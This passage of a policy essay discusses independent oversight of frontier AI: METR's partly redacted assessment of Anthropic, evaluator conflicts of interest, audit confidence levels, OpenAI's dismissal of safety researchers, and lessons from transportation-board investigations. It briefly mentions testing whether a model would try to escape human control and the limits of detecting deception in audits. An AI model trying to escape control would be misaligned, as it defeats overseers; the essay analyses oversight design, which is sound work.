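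In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers couldn't check the redacted evidence and had to trust METR's judgment.

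Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks trust in evaluators who rely on secret evidence is a poor foundation for safety rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on what the figures mean. When AI evaluators use secret evidence and disputed methods, other researchers can't find their mistakes.

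Cotra's objection is weaker for an accident inquiry, because investigators can rerun the job and see whether the model sends power down the wrong line again. The objection is stronger when they ask whether the approver should have foreseen the danger. If experts disagreed in January about how to test long jobs, a board would need to publish enough evidence for readers to decide whether the approver was careless or unlucky.

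### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank that dislikes its supervisors' findings can't send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff.

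Anthropic said that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover personal relationships. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have a conflict. If an AI board applied the same standard to everyone in this small profession, it might have to exclude many more than the 40 people in the recusal example.

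METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, though nobody can tell what an evaluator with fewer ties would have written. Its lack of legal authority is a stronger objection. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that an outsider at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. It notes that banking supervision also began with agreements among the banks before legislators made it binding, so a voluntary arrangement could still lead to a stronger one.

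In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of confidence that an audit might provide. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next requires more private information and looks at the whole company, including how it makes decisions. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet audit at the top two levels.

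An AI board with legal powers would face some of the same technical limits as METR. It could punish a developer for lying, which METR can't do, but only if it detected the lie.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to speak to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

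The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A developer has good reason to protect secrets, and an employee can break a legitimate rule while trying to help an evaluator. But whichever account is true, other OpenAI employees may become more cautious with METR because they have seen three people who worked on safety lose their jobs.

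A public investigator could make it clearer what employees may disclose. California's SB 53 protects some safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. Congress could give employees an explicit right to talk to an AI board and authorize the board to receive trade secrets, so an engineer wouldn't have to guess how much to reveal about the July near misses.

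### How often people follow a board's advice

The transportation board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967. It has no power to enforce them, but by its own count the recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80 per cent.

The average doesn't show how important the rejected recommendations were. If recipients adopted 41 of a board's 50 recommendations, the success rate would be 82 per cent, but the other nine could include the most expensive and the most useful. The FAA, for example, had turned down the smoke detectors and extinguishers that might have saved ValuJet Flight 592.

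The rate also does not show long delays. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 off New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December the board recommended making the vapour in such tanks less likely to ignite. The FAA issued a rule requiring this in 2008 and gave airlines until the end of 2017 to fit the necessary equipment to older aircraft. Railways took even longer to install automatic systems that stop trains before a collision. The board asked for them in 1970, Congress required them in 2008 after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

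Some of this time went into inventing equipment and making it affordable. Software is quicker to change than a fuel tank, so an AI developer might adopt a recommendation within weeks. But if adoption took years, the model would no longer be in use. A board would therefore do more good by recommending better tests for every future model than repairs to one version.

Private companies can ignore the transportation board's recommendations. In September 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit where drivers could use such systems and to check better that drivers were paying attention. The other five replied, but Tesla still had not by February 2020, 881 days later. The 90-day deadline for replies binds the Secretary of Transportation but not carmakers.

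In December 2023, under pressure from the federal road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers. The regulator had its own evidence from hundreds of crashes, so the recall can't be credited entirely to the board. But the board had identified much of the problem six years earlier, and it took a body with power over the company to bring about the recall.

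### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when an army helicopter flew into it over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a route the FAA had set near the approach to one of the airport's runways. Even if pilots flew exactly as instructed, a helicopter on that route could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

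The FAA had the data to see the danger. The transportation board found that between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and an airliner came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Controllers had also raised concerns about helicopter traffic and suggested changes that the FAA did not make.

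Six weeks after the crash, the board urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway. The FAA, which had already restricted helicopters there, permanently closed that part of the route within days. It also searched its data from other airports, found a similar problem at Las Vegas, and changed its procedures there. So the regulator could act quickly on a recommendation, at least soon after a crash that had killed 67 people and drawn national attention.

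In January 2026 the board concluded that the causes included the FAA's choice of route and its failure to review the route and the available data or to act on earlier warnings. It also blamed the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It made 50 recommendations, most of them to the FAA.

As in the ValuJet case, the board was willing to find fault with the FAA. But it had existed throughout the years when the near misses were accumulating, and it didn't stop them. The board has the power to study near misses, but with about 400 staff it spends most of its time on accidents that have already happened, which leaves little time to look for them.

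One of the recommendations, which the board had been making since 2008, was for equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The board estimated that this equipment could have warned the jet's crew almost a minute before the collision. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 to require it on many aircraft, but in February 2026 the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The board had explained the accident convincingly, but its recommendation still faced opposition from people worried about costs and military secrecy.

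An AI approver that received thousands of near-miss reports from developers could be in the FAA's position. In the invented case, two reports of one model losing track of live lines might look minor among 15,000 others. An investigator with direct access to the same database could search for patterns the approver had missed, without waiting for someone to get hurt.

### Sharing staff while separating decisions

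A board could ease the shortage of experts by borrowing people for technical work and keeping the important judgments for itself. Suppose only three of the eight people on each inquiry must be free of conflicts. Those three would decide what to investigate, examine the approver's tests and write the conclusions. The other five would rerun the job and analyse the logs under their direction. Three inquiries would then need nine of the 20 independent experts, and the other 15 people could come from the 40 experts with conflicts.

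A panel of five borrowed experts and three independent members works only if the independent members understand enough to notice when somebody is misleading them. At least one of the three should be able to read the raw logs and repeat an important test. Otherwise the borrowed experts could decide the result by choosing which evidence to show the independent members.

The approver and the investigator could also share a government-funded laboratory, with one set of computers and one team that knew how to run frontier models. Each body would send the team questions. This would be much cheaper than building two laboratories. But the staff who had designed the one-hour tests would have a stake in whether those tests were adequate, so outsiders should examine that question. The investigator would also need a guaranteed share of the computing time, or the approver's deadlines would tend to come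 first.

*Secondment*, in which an expert joins the board for a fixed period and then returns to their employer, could bring in people who know the latest methods. An expert who will return to a developer in six months may not want to annoy it, so university researchers and staff from foreign testing institutes are safer choices for sensitive inquiries. Britain's institute would be an obvious source, but the White House's effort to delay the institute's access to new models suggests cooperation could be difficult.

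Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, disclosure of auditors' financial ties, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also suggest that several auditing organisations could combine their expertise. A small AI board could use such auditors for routine work and keep its own staff for disputed questions.

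### Rights to evidence and duties to answer

More staff won't help if the developer or the approver can refuse to hand over the records. Congress could give the board a *standing right of access*, which would require developers and agencies to keep specified evidence and provide it after any serious incident. METR had to negotiate its access with Anthropic, but the board wouldn't need a new agreement for each inquiry, and a developer couldn't end the board's access after a harsh report.

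After the FAA's resistance over the 737 MAX, Congress would have reason to extend the board's right of access to the approver's internal records too. Before any accident, the board should have staff cleared to read classified records. It could publish a summary and let a judge settle disputes over redactions, so that the people under investigation didn't have the final word.

A general right to search every developer's records would be harder to justify. Those records include medical and personal conversations with chatbots, and a central copy would attract hackers. The board could usually leave the data on the developer's premises and limit its searches to the model and the kind of failure in question.

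To increase the board's influence, Congress could require both the approver and the developer to answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline. Britain's railways have a useful version of this rule. The accident branch normally sends its recommendations to the rail regulator, which must make sure the companies consider them and report back on what the companies have done. An AI approver could do the same, and could have the authority to restrict a model if the developer's answer was poor.

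The approver would also have to respond to recommendations about its own tests, though it might still refuse to change them. If it did, it should have to say what it would do about the danger instead, and by when. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions change after a challenge, which would measure a board's influence better than counting the reports it publishes.

The approver's deadline for replying should depend on the danger. Ninety days is reasonable for a recommendation to redesign a testing programme, but far too long for a fault that could send power down another line tomorrow. For an urgent warning like that, the deadline might be two days. The official who decided to leave the model running would have to sign the reply.
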